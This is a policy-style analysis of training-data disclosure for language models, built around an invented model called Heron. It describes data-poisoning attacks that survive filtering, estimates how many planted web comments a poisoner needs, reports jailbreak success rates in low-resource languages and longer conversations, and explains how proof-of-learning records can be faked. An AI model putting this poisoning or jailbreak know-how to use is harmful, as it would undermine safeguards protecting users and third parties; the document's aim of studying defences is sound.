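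Draganov and colleagues tested how well a defender could filter out poisoned data under unusually favourable conditions. They instructed one model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. One of the remaining answers gave 15°C in Fahrenheit. The fine-tuned models still came to favour the target, even when the model that wrote the answers came from a different company.

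The researchers tried 11 defences that examine or change the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. After training on the pro-Reagan data with no defence, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of its answers to the relevant questions. This fell only to 64% when the data was first filtered by a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and to 60% when every answer in the data was rewritten. The same filtering method caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

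These results are strong evidence that inspecting data can fail, but weaker evidence about what an outsider could achieve, because all the fine-tuning examples in the main experiments came from the poisoned source. Draganov and colleagues also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. Questioning the finished models worked better than filtering the data. A judge found something wrong with the answers in every test of the standard attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the model expressed the opinion only after a trigger.

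Average success rates can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make image classifiers misclassify particular pictures of planes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40%. Draganov and colleagues found similar variation when they tried to make models favour 30 public figures, and could not reliably predict which attacks would work best.

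The attacker in the image experiments knew all the clean training data, the model's design and its training method. Xu and colleagues report that such attacks do much worse when the attacker must use a substitute model. This suggests that secrecy can sometimes weaken attacks considerably, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from hiding the data. The finding also concerns attacks on a single chosen picture, which may depend more on training details than backdoors do.

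Defenders can use the same information. Xu and colleagues predicted which pictures were most vulnerable by training models on unpoisoned data and recording how consistently the models classified each picture. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on the pictures classified least consistently, but on those classified most consistently, they succeeded only 47% of the time for some target categories. A developer could run this test on its own data without publishing anything, then give the most vulnerable cases extra protection.

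### Past data and future collection

Nobody can poison a finished model by editing the websites it learned from. Describing past training data therefore seems much safer than announcing what a developer will collect next, but only if nobody collects from the same sources after the disclosure. For example, a published list of image addresses records a choice made years ago, but a poisoner can still use it to see what the next user will download.

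The distinction is harder to maintain when a developer reuses the same sources. Suppose the company behind Heron retrains it every three months on a fresh crawl of the same websites. The company's description of the spring data would then be a good forecast of the summer data. Publishing only after a model is finished would not help, because the next crawl might start the following week.

Domain names would probably be the most useful part of that forecast. Suppose Heron's crawler visits 30% of the sites where an outsider could leave comments, and that a comment is as likely to survive as in the study by Graf and colleagues. Without a list of sites, a poisoner would need to leave about 21,000 comments to get 250 into the data. With a complete list, about 6,300 would be enough. The list therefore adds a real risk, though someone who can post 6,300 comments automatically can probably post 21,000.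 It might matter more to a poisoner who wanted to avoid attention, since a smaller campaign is easier to hide.

The other facts would help an attacker less. The crawl repeats every three months, so a lasting comment would still be there for the next one, whatever its exact dates. The total size would still matter little for a backdoor. Mixture weights could point to a source that the company repeats in training, but this would help only if the company intends to use similar weights again.

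The company could also make its past data less useful for predicting what it will collect next. It could vary the order and timing of its visits, which would help against short-lived edits but not against lasting comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. For sites on a published list, the company could use only copies it had saved before the list came out. A poisoner who read the list would then be too late, but the model would miss the sites' newer content, which is often the main reason for retraining.

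If the company bought the patient forum's archive once and will not collect from it again, no post written today can reach Heron through the forum. Naming the forum would then not help a poisoner, although it could still expose the patients. If the company instead buys a new copy every three months, anyone who joins the forum can write text that the next version of Heron may learn from. In that case, the company could tell a regulator about the arrangement now and name the forum publicly after the last purchase.

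## Jailbreak discovery and the case for secrecy

Someone looking for a jailbreak, unlike a poisoner, can start with the finished model, and knowing what was in its training data could help them decide where to look. A model may learn dozens of languages and almost any subject from the huge range of web pages used in pretraining. Safety training data usually covers less, because people write or check much of it, often only in English. A model may therefore be able to answer a dangerous question in a language in which it has had almost no training to refuse one.

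### Languages as weak spots

Researchers often class a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, as Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) explain in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. Zingg and colleagues think a model may know such a language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise that the request is harmful.

In 2023, attacks in low-resource languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to a review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). In another early study, about 83% of attempted jailbreaks in Swahili produced unsafe responses. Onuoha and colleagues report that single requests in such languages mostly failed against newer commercial models in 2026. Longer conversations in the same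 languages still produced harmful responses roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the language.

Tests that include more ordinary requests show smaller differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Both are open-weight models that are now well behind the best. The share of acceptable responses in each language was within about 10–15% of the share in English. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts.

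Japanese and Korean have plenty of text on the web, so a list of low-resource languages would be an imperfect guide to a model's weak spots. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. These results come from a single run per language with few annotators, so small differences may not mean much. The models also gave more off-topic or meaningless answers in lower-resource languages, which would limit the value of those languages to an attacker.

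Part of the cause seems to be that safety training carries over poorly from English. *LSR* (2026), a set of safety tests in West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers correlational evidence from models' internal representations, where requests in the languages it studied were only weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English.

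Training data may not explain every failure, because companies also run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both perform worse outside English. If the filters are at fault, even a complete copy of the safety training data wouldn't show where the weak spots are.

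### Adding safety data in more languages

The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse harmful requests in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a dataset mainly for European languages, notes that few studies have tried this kind of training. The results so far are encouraging. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, a project that generated 386,000 examples in nine languages and had native speakers validate them. A model trained on these examples to screen for harmful content did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. It also worked in languages missing from its training data.

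More data doesn't always help. In a study of Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another experiment, training models to imitate another model's refusals raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, until the researchers removed the ambiguous examples. Further training on a new language can also weaken a model's safeguards, even if the text is harmless.

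A table of the number of safety examples in each language could therefore mislead both an auditor and an attacker. A model might be less safe in a language with 5,000 poor examples than in one with 1,000 good ones, and safety training in other languages might carry over to a language with none.

Onuoha and colleagues audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 public safety datasets separately and found gaps that a simple count would miss. In one project that processed Hausa and Swahili in the same way, the Hausa translations of policy material fell below the project's own quality threshold, while the Swahili ones passed comfortably. None of the datasets had native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. The audit didn't cover commercial developers' private data, so it doesn't establish that any particular model has the same gaps.

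### What a disclosure adds to querying the model

If Heron's developer published the share of each language and subject in the model's pretraining data, an attacker would learn which languages are rarest in it. But anyone can already look up the languages in Common Crawl, and tokenizers reveal more about a particular developer's choices. When Hayase and colleagues inferred language shares from tokenizers trained on mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error was only about 0.014 percentage points per language. They estimated that 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer. The model's own mixture may be somewhat different, but that wouldn't matter much because an attacker only needs a rough list of languages to try.

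Zingg and colleagues write that open data could make it easier for attackers to choose a language, but they cite no measurement and ask future researchers to quantify the risk. No experiment has compared attackers who know how much of a model's training data is in each language with attackers who don't.

Knowing which subjects the training data covers is even less useful for finding jailbreaks. If a developer discloses that it removed texts about dangerous pathogens, an attacker learns that the model probably contains little information about them. Zingg and colleagues consider this kind of filtering one of the few safeguards that hold up even after a developer publishes a model's weights.

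The categories covered by safety training data look more sensitive, because a missing category might be a weak spot. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring how much a list of these categories would help an attacker. The researchers used Tulu 3, a small model whose developer had published its safety data. The data covers 36 topics, some about harm and others about requests that a model can't sensibly answer, such as a question about its dreams. The researchers asked the model which topics it would refuse to discuss, ran an automated search limited to 1,000 prompts, and compared the results with the published data.

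| Topics in the safety data | Total | Found by asking | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful language, misuse, misinformation, privacy and other harms | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| All topics | 36 | 28 | 30 |

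Asking the model was enough to find every harm-related topic. The published list would have added eight others, none of much use to an attacker. Other models may reveal less when asked. When Rager and colleagues asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 the same question, its answers did not reveal the politically sensitive topics it refused to discuss, though the automated search found them. The study also measured how many topics an outsider could identify, but nobody has measured whether a list of categories makes jailbreaks succeed more often.

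Companies already publish some of this in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum states that safety training is rare outside English and, where it exists, covers only a few high-resource languages. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it named cybersecurity as an area of concern and said that a less capable model would answer queries on some topics. The announcement described the model's safeguards, not its training data, but it gave attackers similar information.

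A detailed breakdown could help an attacker more. Suppose Heron's developer published a table of its refusal examples by language and subject, with 50 languages and 20 subjects. Only 1,500 of the examples are not in English, so most of the 1,000 combinations would have few or none. An attacker without the table could try every combination ten times with 10,000 queries. If Heron's weights were public, the attacker could run those queries privately and cheaply. A commercial service might notice thousands of harmful requests and ban the account, so the table could help the attacker avoid being caught and save some money. Even then, the attacker could only guess from an empty cell that Heron might fail there.

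The safety examples would give an attacker the most information that is hard to get by querying the model. A query returns one response, whereas the examples contain the developer's wording of harmful requests and its decisions about borderline cases. Someone could also train a similar model on them and study its refusals without the developer knowing. Some examples might also contain dangerous details. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this for test questions on weapons and cyberattacks, and recommends publishing methods and overall results while keeping the sensitive questions private. The same approach would suit safety training data.

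Publishing the examples also helps auditors, though. Rager and colleagues could check their search only because Tulu 3's safety data was public. They then used it on models whose data was private, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity had modified to remove political censorship. Perplexity's own tests had found no censorship in the modified model, but the search found some in a compressed copy of it. No experiment has measured how much published examples help an attacker, so developers have to weigh a demonstrated benefit against a plausible risk of unknown size.

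### The argument for secrecy

The case for keeping these facts from the public rests on four premises:

1. Facts about training data make a model's weak spots easier to find.
2. Defenders can't make equally good use of the same facts.
3. Developers can't easily repair a weak spot once someone has found it.
4. The resulting harm can fall on people who never use the model.

Two ideas from computer security support openness instead. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond popularised the "many eyes" argument that if enough people examine a program's code, someone will find each bug easily. Zingg and colleagues cite Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and a joint statement published by Mozilla as examples of the view that openness makes AI more secure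 too.

The first premise is plausible, but the evidence on querying suggests that the effect is often small. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should also plan for an attacker who already knows the facts. However, a cipher has a key that its users can keep secret and replace after a leak, and safety training has no equivalent. The principle is also a rule for designing systems, so it doesn't oblige a developer to publish a weakness in a system that fails to meet it. A developer could reasonably keep a particular gap private while fixing it, as long as it didn't rely on secrecy instead of a fix.

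Zingg and colleagues argue that defenders benefit less because models are hard to interpret. People write code to be readable, and a reviewer can often work out what a line does. But no one can read all of a large model's pretraining data or reliably predict from it how the model will behave. Even in software, making code public doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find its flaws. They cite research that found no significant difference in the number or severity of flaws between open and closed programs, as well as flaws in open code that went unnoticed for years.

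This objection is much stronger for pretraining data than for safety data. At one example a minute, a person could read Heron's 30,000 refusals in 500 hours, but its two billion pretraining documents would take nearly 4,000 years. Onuoha and colleagues could see that self-harm was missing from the Hausa and Swahili material without tracing any document's effect on a model. Three people with access to public datasets found that gap, which is roughly what we would expect if the many-eyes argument is right.

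Models are harder to repair than most software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, and users can install the update automatically. Zingg and colleagues report that further training and attempts to remove knowledge from a model are unreliable, and can merely hide the problem. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but expensive, and even a retrained model can produce something unsafe. Still, a flaw that is hard to patch isn't necessarily permanent. Researchers published the simplest language weakness in 2023, and developers had largely closed it by 2026, though the timing doesn't prove that publication caused the improvement. The failures in longer conversations show that a partial repair can leave considerable risk.

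The last premise is where models differ most clearly from ordinary software. A company has a reason to install a security update because the update protects it, but a person who wants a model's help to build a weapon has good reason to keep the vulnerable version. The victims may never have used the model. If the weights are public, the developer can't recall them.

Zingg and colleagues discuss fully transparent models, where much of the danger comes from publishing the weights. Anyone with the weights can search for weak spots privately and without limit, so facts about the training data save them relatively little work. Those facts may help more in attacking a closed model, where the company can restrict and monitor queries, but that company can also change its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker than the four premises together suggest, because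 disclosing data helps attackers least with open-weight models, where harm is hardest to contain.

Supporters of open models can also point to their value for research. Zingg and colleagues concede that much of what is known about language models' vulnerabilities came from open-weight models, and that researchers applied it to closed ones. Users can also add their own safeguards to an open model. Another reply, supported by Kapoor and colleagues' test of marginal risk, is that attackers already succeed often without inside knowledge. Zingg and colleagues answer that finding a weakness depends mostly on how much computing power someone will use, and that attackers may be willing to use more because they benefit directly. If so, a disclosure would mainly reduce the computing power an attack needs, and its importance would depend on how much attacks need already.

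Secrecy about training data can also harm users. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which an open-weight OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people without being jailbroken. A public breakdown of the safety data by language might help regulators and Hausa speakers anticipate such failures. An attacker could find them without the breakdown by asking the model a few questions.

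### An experiment on revealing a defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much one small disclosure weakens the security of image classifiers. An attacker can fool these classifiers by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker prepares the picture on a practice model and then submits it to the target. Some targets in the study had defences against such pictures, and the only fact disclosed was whether the target was defended.

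Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when the practice model matched the target in this respect. The table shows how often targets misclassified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under one of the attacks.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended practice model | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended practice model | 34.8% | 36.4% |

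If the developer reveals its choice, its best option is to defend the model. The attacker then practises on a defended model and gets an error rate of 36.4%. If the developer keeps its choice secret, it can do slightly better by leaving the model undefended at random 21.5% of the time. An attacker who practises on an undefended model then expects

0.215 × 58.2% + 0.785 × 30.0% ≈ 36.1%,

and one who practises on a defended model expects the same. Transparency therefore costs the developer about 0.3 percentage points.

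Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for each of nine attacks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine, disclosure helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

These effects are small and depend on the developer being willing to leave its model undefended some of the time. A developer that always defends its models gains nothing from hiding this if attackers already expect it. Fenaux and colleagues argue that secrecy could help more when a developer can choose among several defences, but they didn't test this.

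The experiment supports the idea that a true statement about a defence can help an attacker, even if it is only a yes or no. But it provides very little evidence about training data, because the method assumes that the attacker can already get that data and so can't measure the effect of hiding it. Its attackers also couldn't question the target before attacking, whereas most people looking for jailbreaks can. On the other hand, a set of safety examples contains far more information than a yes or no, so the figures aren't an upper limit on the risk.

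Tulu 3 would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give two groups the same model and the same number of queries, show only one group the model's safety training data, and compare how often each got past the safeguards. Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would indicate whether the data helps mainly when queries are limited, as they are for an attacker a company might ban.

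## Disclosures that can be checked without showing the data

If a developer keeps its training data secret, readers have to trust its description of the data. Even if the developer of Heron, the invented language model, published the training corpus, outsiders couldn't confirm that the model was trained only on that corpus.

Developers can use cryptography and specialised chips to prove some facts about their training data without revealing it. Researchers have tested these methods on small models and on short stretches of training, but not on the full training of a leading model.

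### Published data and published weights

Users can rebuild an open-source program from its published code and check that the result is identical to the program the developer distributes. Zingg and colleagues explain why users can't do the same with a large language model, even if the developer publishes the data, code and weights. Few organisations could afford to retrain the model or assemble the same hardware. Researchers have proposed cheaper checks, but none is yet robust and efficient enough for the largest models.

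A second training run would also almost certainly produce different weights. Computers round the result of each sum, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The chips that train models do many additions at once, in an order that can vary from run to run.

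Developers could keep the order fixed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that doing so slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters. One common way of splitting larger models across chips still has no low-overhead solution. Exact repeatability also would not make retraining affordable.

Shen and colleagues suggest using a model's predictions to check that the developer used the data it disclosed. This check wouldn't reveal whether the developer also used data it didn't disclose. Even if outsiders guessed which undisclosed texts to test for, *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to detect a text is not evidence that it was absent.

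### Committing to a dataset

A commitment is a short published code that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. The same document always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly find two documents that share one. Real codes are numbers of up to 78 digits, but two digits are enough for an illustration. Suppose a corpus has four documents, sorted by code:

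| Position | Document | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News article | 17 |
| 2 | Chapter of a novel | 42 |
| 3 | Computer program | 58 |
| 4 | Forum post | 93 |

The developer combines the codes as follows:

1. Hash the codes 17 and 42 together, which gives 26.
2. Hash the codes 58 and 93 together, which gives 80.
3. Hash 26 and 80 together, which gives 35.
4. Publish 35.

This structure is a Merkle tree, and 35 is its root. Changing one word in any document would change that document's code and every code above it, including the root. If the developer alters the dataset later, others can therefore detect it.

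To prove that the chapter is included, the developer gives the novelist the codes 17 and 80. She hashes her chapter and gets 42, hashes 17 and 42 together to get 26, and hashes 26 and 80 together to get 35. This matches the published root, so the chapter must be in the dataset. She hasn't seen any other documents. For Heron's two billion documents, she would need only 31 codes, or about one kilobyte.

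Suppose another writer has an essay whose code is 71. The developer shows that 58 and 93 are next to each other in positions 3 and 4, and supplies 26 so that the writer can check them against the root. The essay can't be in the list, because its code would have to come between 58 and 93.

This proof of absence works only if the whole list is in order, which the developer must also prove. An ordinary Merkle tree can hold documents in any order, so it can't directly prove absence, as *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) notes. *CoSMeTIC* (2026), a system for clinical research, uses a sparse Merkle tree, which has a fixed place for every possible code. The developer can then prove that a document is absent by showing that its place is empty.

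Both kinds of proof apply only to exact copies. If a website added a line to the essay before Heron's crawler collected it, the collected copy would have a different code, and the developer could truthfully prove that the original was absent. A search of the text itself can find some partial copies. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search of 8.3 tebibytes of training data released for OLMo 2, an open model. The search found shared passages of at least 40 words but could miss shorter or heavily paraphrased ones.

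### Why the codes need protection

If the developer published every document's code, anyone could check whether a particular document was in the training data without asking the developer. An employer could hash a forum post and look for its code in the list.

An attacker could also guess documents they had never seen. Suppose a clinic's standard letter varies only in the patient's date of birth and diagnosis, with 500 possible diagnoses. There are about 18 million possible letters, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in under a minute. Any match would reveal a patient's date of birth and diagnosis. Publishing only the root doesn't fully prevent this, because each proof reveals a few other codes. For example, the novelist received the code 17 and could use it to test guesses about the news article.

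The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds to each document before hashing it. The developer reveals a document's salt only to prove that the document is included. Without the salt, an attacker who guessed the clinic's letter correctly still couldn't recognise its code.

Salts make absence harder to prove, because the developer could choose a salt that gave the essay an unused code. A keyed hash avoids this problem because the developer commits to one secret key at the start, uses it to compute every code, and proves for each query that it used the same key. Nobody else can compute the codes, so every query has to go through the developer, who can limit who asks and how often.

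### Linking the data to the model

A developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. Several methods try to connect the committed data to the finished model.

| Method | What it can prove | What the verifier must trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying parts of training | The recorded data produced the recorded changes in the weights | Whoever does the replaying, or the software that does it | 2 billion parameters |
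| Zero-knowledge proof | A training step used the committed data and followed the declared method | The cryptography and the proof software | 13 billion parameters, for fine-tuning a small set of added weights |
| Attested hardware | A particular program produced the model from particular data | The chip makers, and the chips' resistance to tampering | 124 million parameters for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning |
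| Proof of a property | A statement such as "at most 2% of the data came from source X" | The labels on the data, plus the cryptography or the chips | None by itself, because it concerns the dataset |

### Replaying parts of training

In a proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between copies. A verifier chooses some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. But *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a cheat could produce false records that passed, for example by starting from weights close to the finished model or by making data that pushed the weights in the desired direction.

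In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter goal called proof of training data, in which the developer must convince a verifier of which data produced the weights. Their method derives the random starting weights and the order of the data from the hashes of all the documents. Changing one document changes both, so the developer can't tailor documents to weights it already knows.

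The verifier also uses the fact that a model tends to predict a text best just after training on it. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on the text the developer claims to have just used, the verifier has reason to repeat that part of the training. These tests took about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting the repeated training.

Choi and colleagues tested models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their method would miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few intervals, so they say it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. The verifier has to see the data and the weights, although *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on computers that both sides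 trust.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the overhead by recording a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replaying a random 1% of updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. They report a near-certain chance of detecting undeclared data when there is enough of it to poison the model effectively.

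Smaller additions could escape. If a developer slips undeclared text into *k* updates, the chance that the replays include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^*k*.

The chance of detecting hidden training data is 92% if the data spans 250 updates but only 1% if it fits in a single update. Choi and colleagues' main model processed about 490,000 tokens per update, enough for several novels, so the method is much better suited to finding a large hidden source than one pirated book.

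In Liu and Sharma's practical version, the replaying software runs on the developer's own machines. They scramble it and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and a reason to cheat. The verifier also needs the training data for full protection, which includes checking a developer's claim to have left a document out.

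### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer writes the training computation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers, including the hidden data and weights, that satisfy them all. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker, and can usually check the proof within seconds.

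Producing the proof is the difficult part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the VeriLoRA system took two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps for the largest model would take nearly three days. Pretraining would require much more proving, because it adjusts all the weights over many more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a large training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

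They also point out that these proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while training chips round their results. So the developer proves a slightly different computation from the one it ran. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that many systems also reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Some systems handle large models by proving something easier. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights before an auditor chooses a test text, then proves how well the model predicts that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this to test a passage from a novel, but the result would be evidence from membership inference, which is uncertain and would not prove what the developer trained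 on.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for auditing full pretraining. The developer would publish the root of its dataset before training. An auditor would pick random documents from the committed data, and the developer would prove that it had run a first training step on them. The auditor would then challenge random later steps, using independent recordings of the traffic between the developer's computers to catch invented records. The researchers estimate that the system would add about 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs for a model with 405 billion parameters. But they haven't built it, and they expect even a working demonstration to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest models do.

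### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. In a process called attestation, the chip can hash the program, its inputs and its outputs, and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer certifies. Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

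*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip to attest the training of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The overhead was less than 11% for common operations, but much higher for calculating a statistic about a dataset stored outside the protected memory. Hashing every record as it was read, to detect any changes to the file, lengthened that job from 332 minutes to 577. With the dataset in protected memory, attestation added about four seconds.

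Their security analysis excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to memory, and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or other side effects. These omissions are serious when the developer is the one who might cheat, because it may own the building and the machines.

Zingg and colleagues note that attested training gives the public full assurance only if the data, code and weights are open. Otherwise a reader sees a signed hash of the dataset but can't tell what the dataset contains. A developer can reduce this problem by also proving a fact about the hashed data.

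### Proving a property of hidden data

Suppose Heron's developer wants to prove that at most 2% of its training documents came from patient forums. It can attach a source label to each document before committing to the dataset, then prove that documents labelled as patient-forum posts make up no more than 2% of the total. The verifier learns that the claim is true, but not the exact share or which forum supplied the posts.

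*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes limits of this kind in its zero-knowledge proofs, and its commitment covers each document's source and licence. *Laminator* (2024) uses attested hardware to prove statistics about a dataset, such as the ratio of men to women. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets auditors choose their own questions about the committed data and receive answers with proofs.

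For a very large corpus, the developer could prove a claim about a random sample instead. If the share in the whole corpus exceeds the share in a sample of *n* documents by *t* or more, the sample is misleadingly low. The probability of this is at most

*e*^(−2*nt*²).

When *t* is one percentage point, a sample of about 35,000 documents is enough to reduce this probability to 1 in 1,000, whatever the size of the corpus. If 1% of the sample came from forums, the developer could say with 99.9% confidence that the true share was below 2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on such a sample inside the proof, so that the auditor never sees the documents. But a sample could easily miss rare material, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B.

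The main weakness is that the proof relies on the developer's own labels. If the developer labels posts from patient forums as ordinary web pages, it can produce a valid proof that no data came from patient forums. Someone would still have to check the labels, for example by inspecting a sample, or the sources would have to sign the documents they supplied. Proving an exact figure also leaves the risk that someone will compare it with a later figure and work out whose data changed.

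### What proofs change for attackers

A proof makes a coarse disclosure more credible without making it more detailed. If a proof shows that at most 2% of Heron's documents came from patient forums, an attacker learns only that this claim is true.

A proof of membership is more dangerous, because it would give an employer better evidence about a forum post than any membership inference attack. But proofs could also help people trust a developer's privacy measures. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, which proves that a developer carried out differentially private training as promised, though the largest model it has handled has only 11.2 million parameters. Proving which data a developer used does not prevent extraction, because the model will have memorised the same text either way.

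A commitment could limit a dishonest developer or insider. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could commit to a dataset and then use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents to train on, and in what order. An insider couldn't be sure that a few planted documents would be chosen, so they might have to plant more and risk discovery. Users would still need proof that the developer had trained on the chosen documents. A commitment doesn't stop an outside poisoner, because the developer would collect and commit to the poisoner's documents like any others.

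Heron's developer could prove that at least 1,000 of the refusal examples in its safety training data were not in English, without publishing any of them. An auditor would learn that some of the training was multilingual, but not whether the examples were any good. If the developer offered separate proofs for only 20 languages, attackers might guess where the gaps were.

### Undeclared data

A proof that no undeclared data was used has to cover the entire training run, from random starting weights to the finished model. Otherwise, a developer could train on the patient forum first and prove only the later training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem for a public data trust trying to confirm that a developer used only the trust's data. A developer could also fine-tune the model on undeclared text after the last proof.

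Monitoring the developer's computers helps only if the verifier knows about all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, but does not cover undeclared computers. A developer could train another model on the forum elsewhere, have it write new text, and declare that text as synthetic data. Even a perfect proof of Heron's training wouldn't reveal where the other model's knowledge came from.

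Customers who use a model over the internet can't see which weights the company is running, so the company would have to prove that too. Xia and colleagues report that the zkLLM system took almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

A developer can publish a salted commitment now, before these problems are solved. Hashing the documents takes very little compute compared with training on them. If a court or regulator later examines the data, they can use the commitment to check that the developer hasn't removed or changed anything since publishing it. They would still need other evidence that the developer committed to everything it used.

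## Restricted access: letting some people see more than the public

An auditor looking for medical records in a training corpus has to read text that should not be published. Restricted access lets approved people examine such data under rules and supervision. Statistical agencies have long offered it to researchers who need more detail than public tables provide. Courts and regulators now use versions of it for technology companies' data.

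### Inside a research data centre

The US government and its partners run more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly on college campuses and inside Federal Reserve Banks. An economist might use one to follow the same workers from employer to employer, which requires individual records. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* sets out the steps:

1. The researcher proposes a project. It must have a statistical purpose, benefit the Bureau's own work and be impossible with public data. The Bureau takes up to 12 weeks to decide.
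2. The government takes the researcher's fingerprints and investigates their background. The researcher then swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality, with legal penalties for breaking it.
3. The researcher works inside the centre, without a phone or the internet. Some projects later qualify for remote access.
4. Staff check every result before it leaves, which usually takes about six weeks.

The checkers generally allow estimates from statistical models, such as how much wages rise with each year of schooling. They limit summary tables and never release information about a particular person or business. Even describing a finding in words may require clearance.

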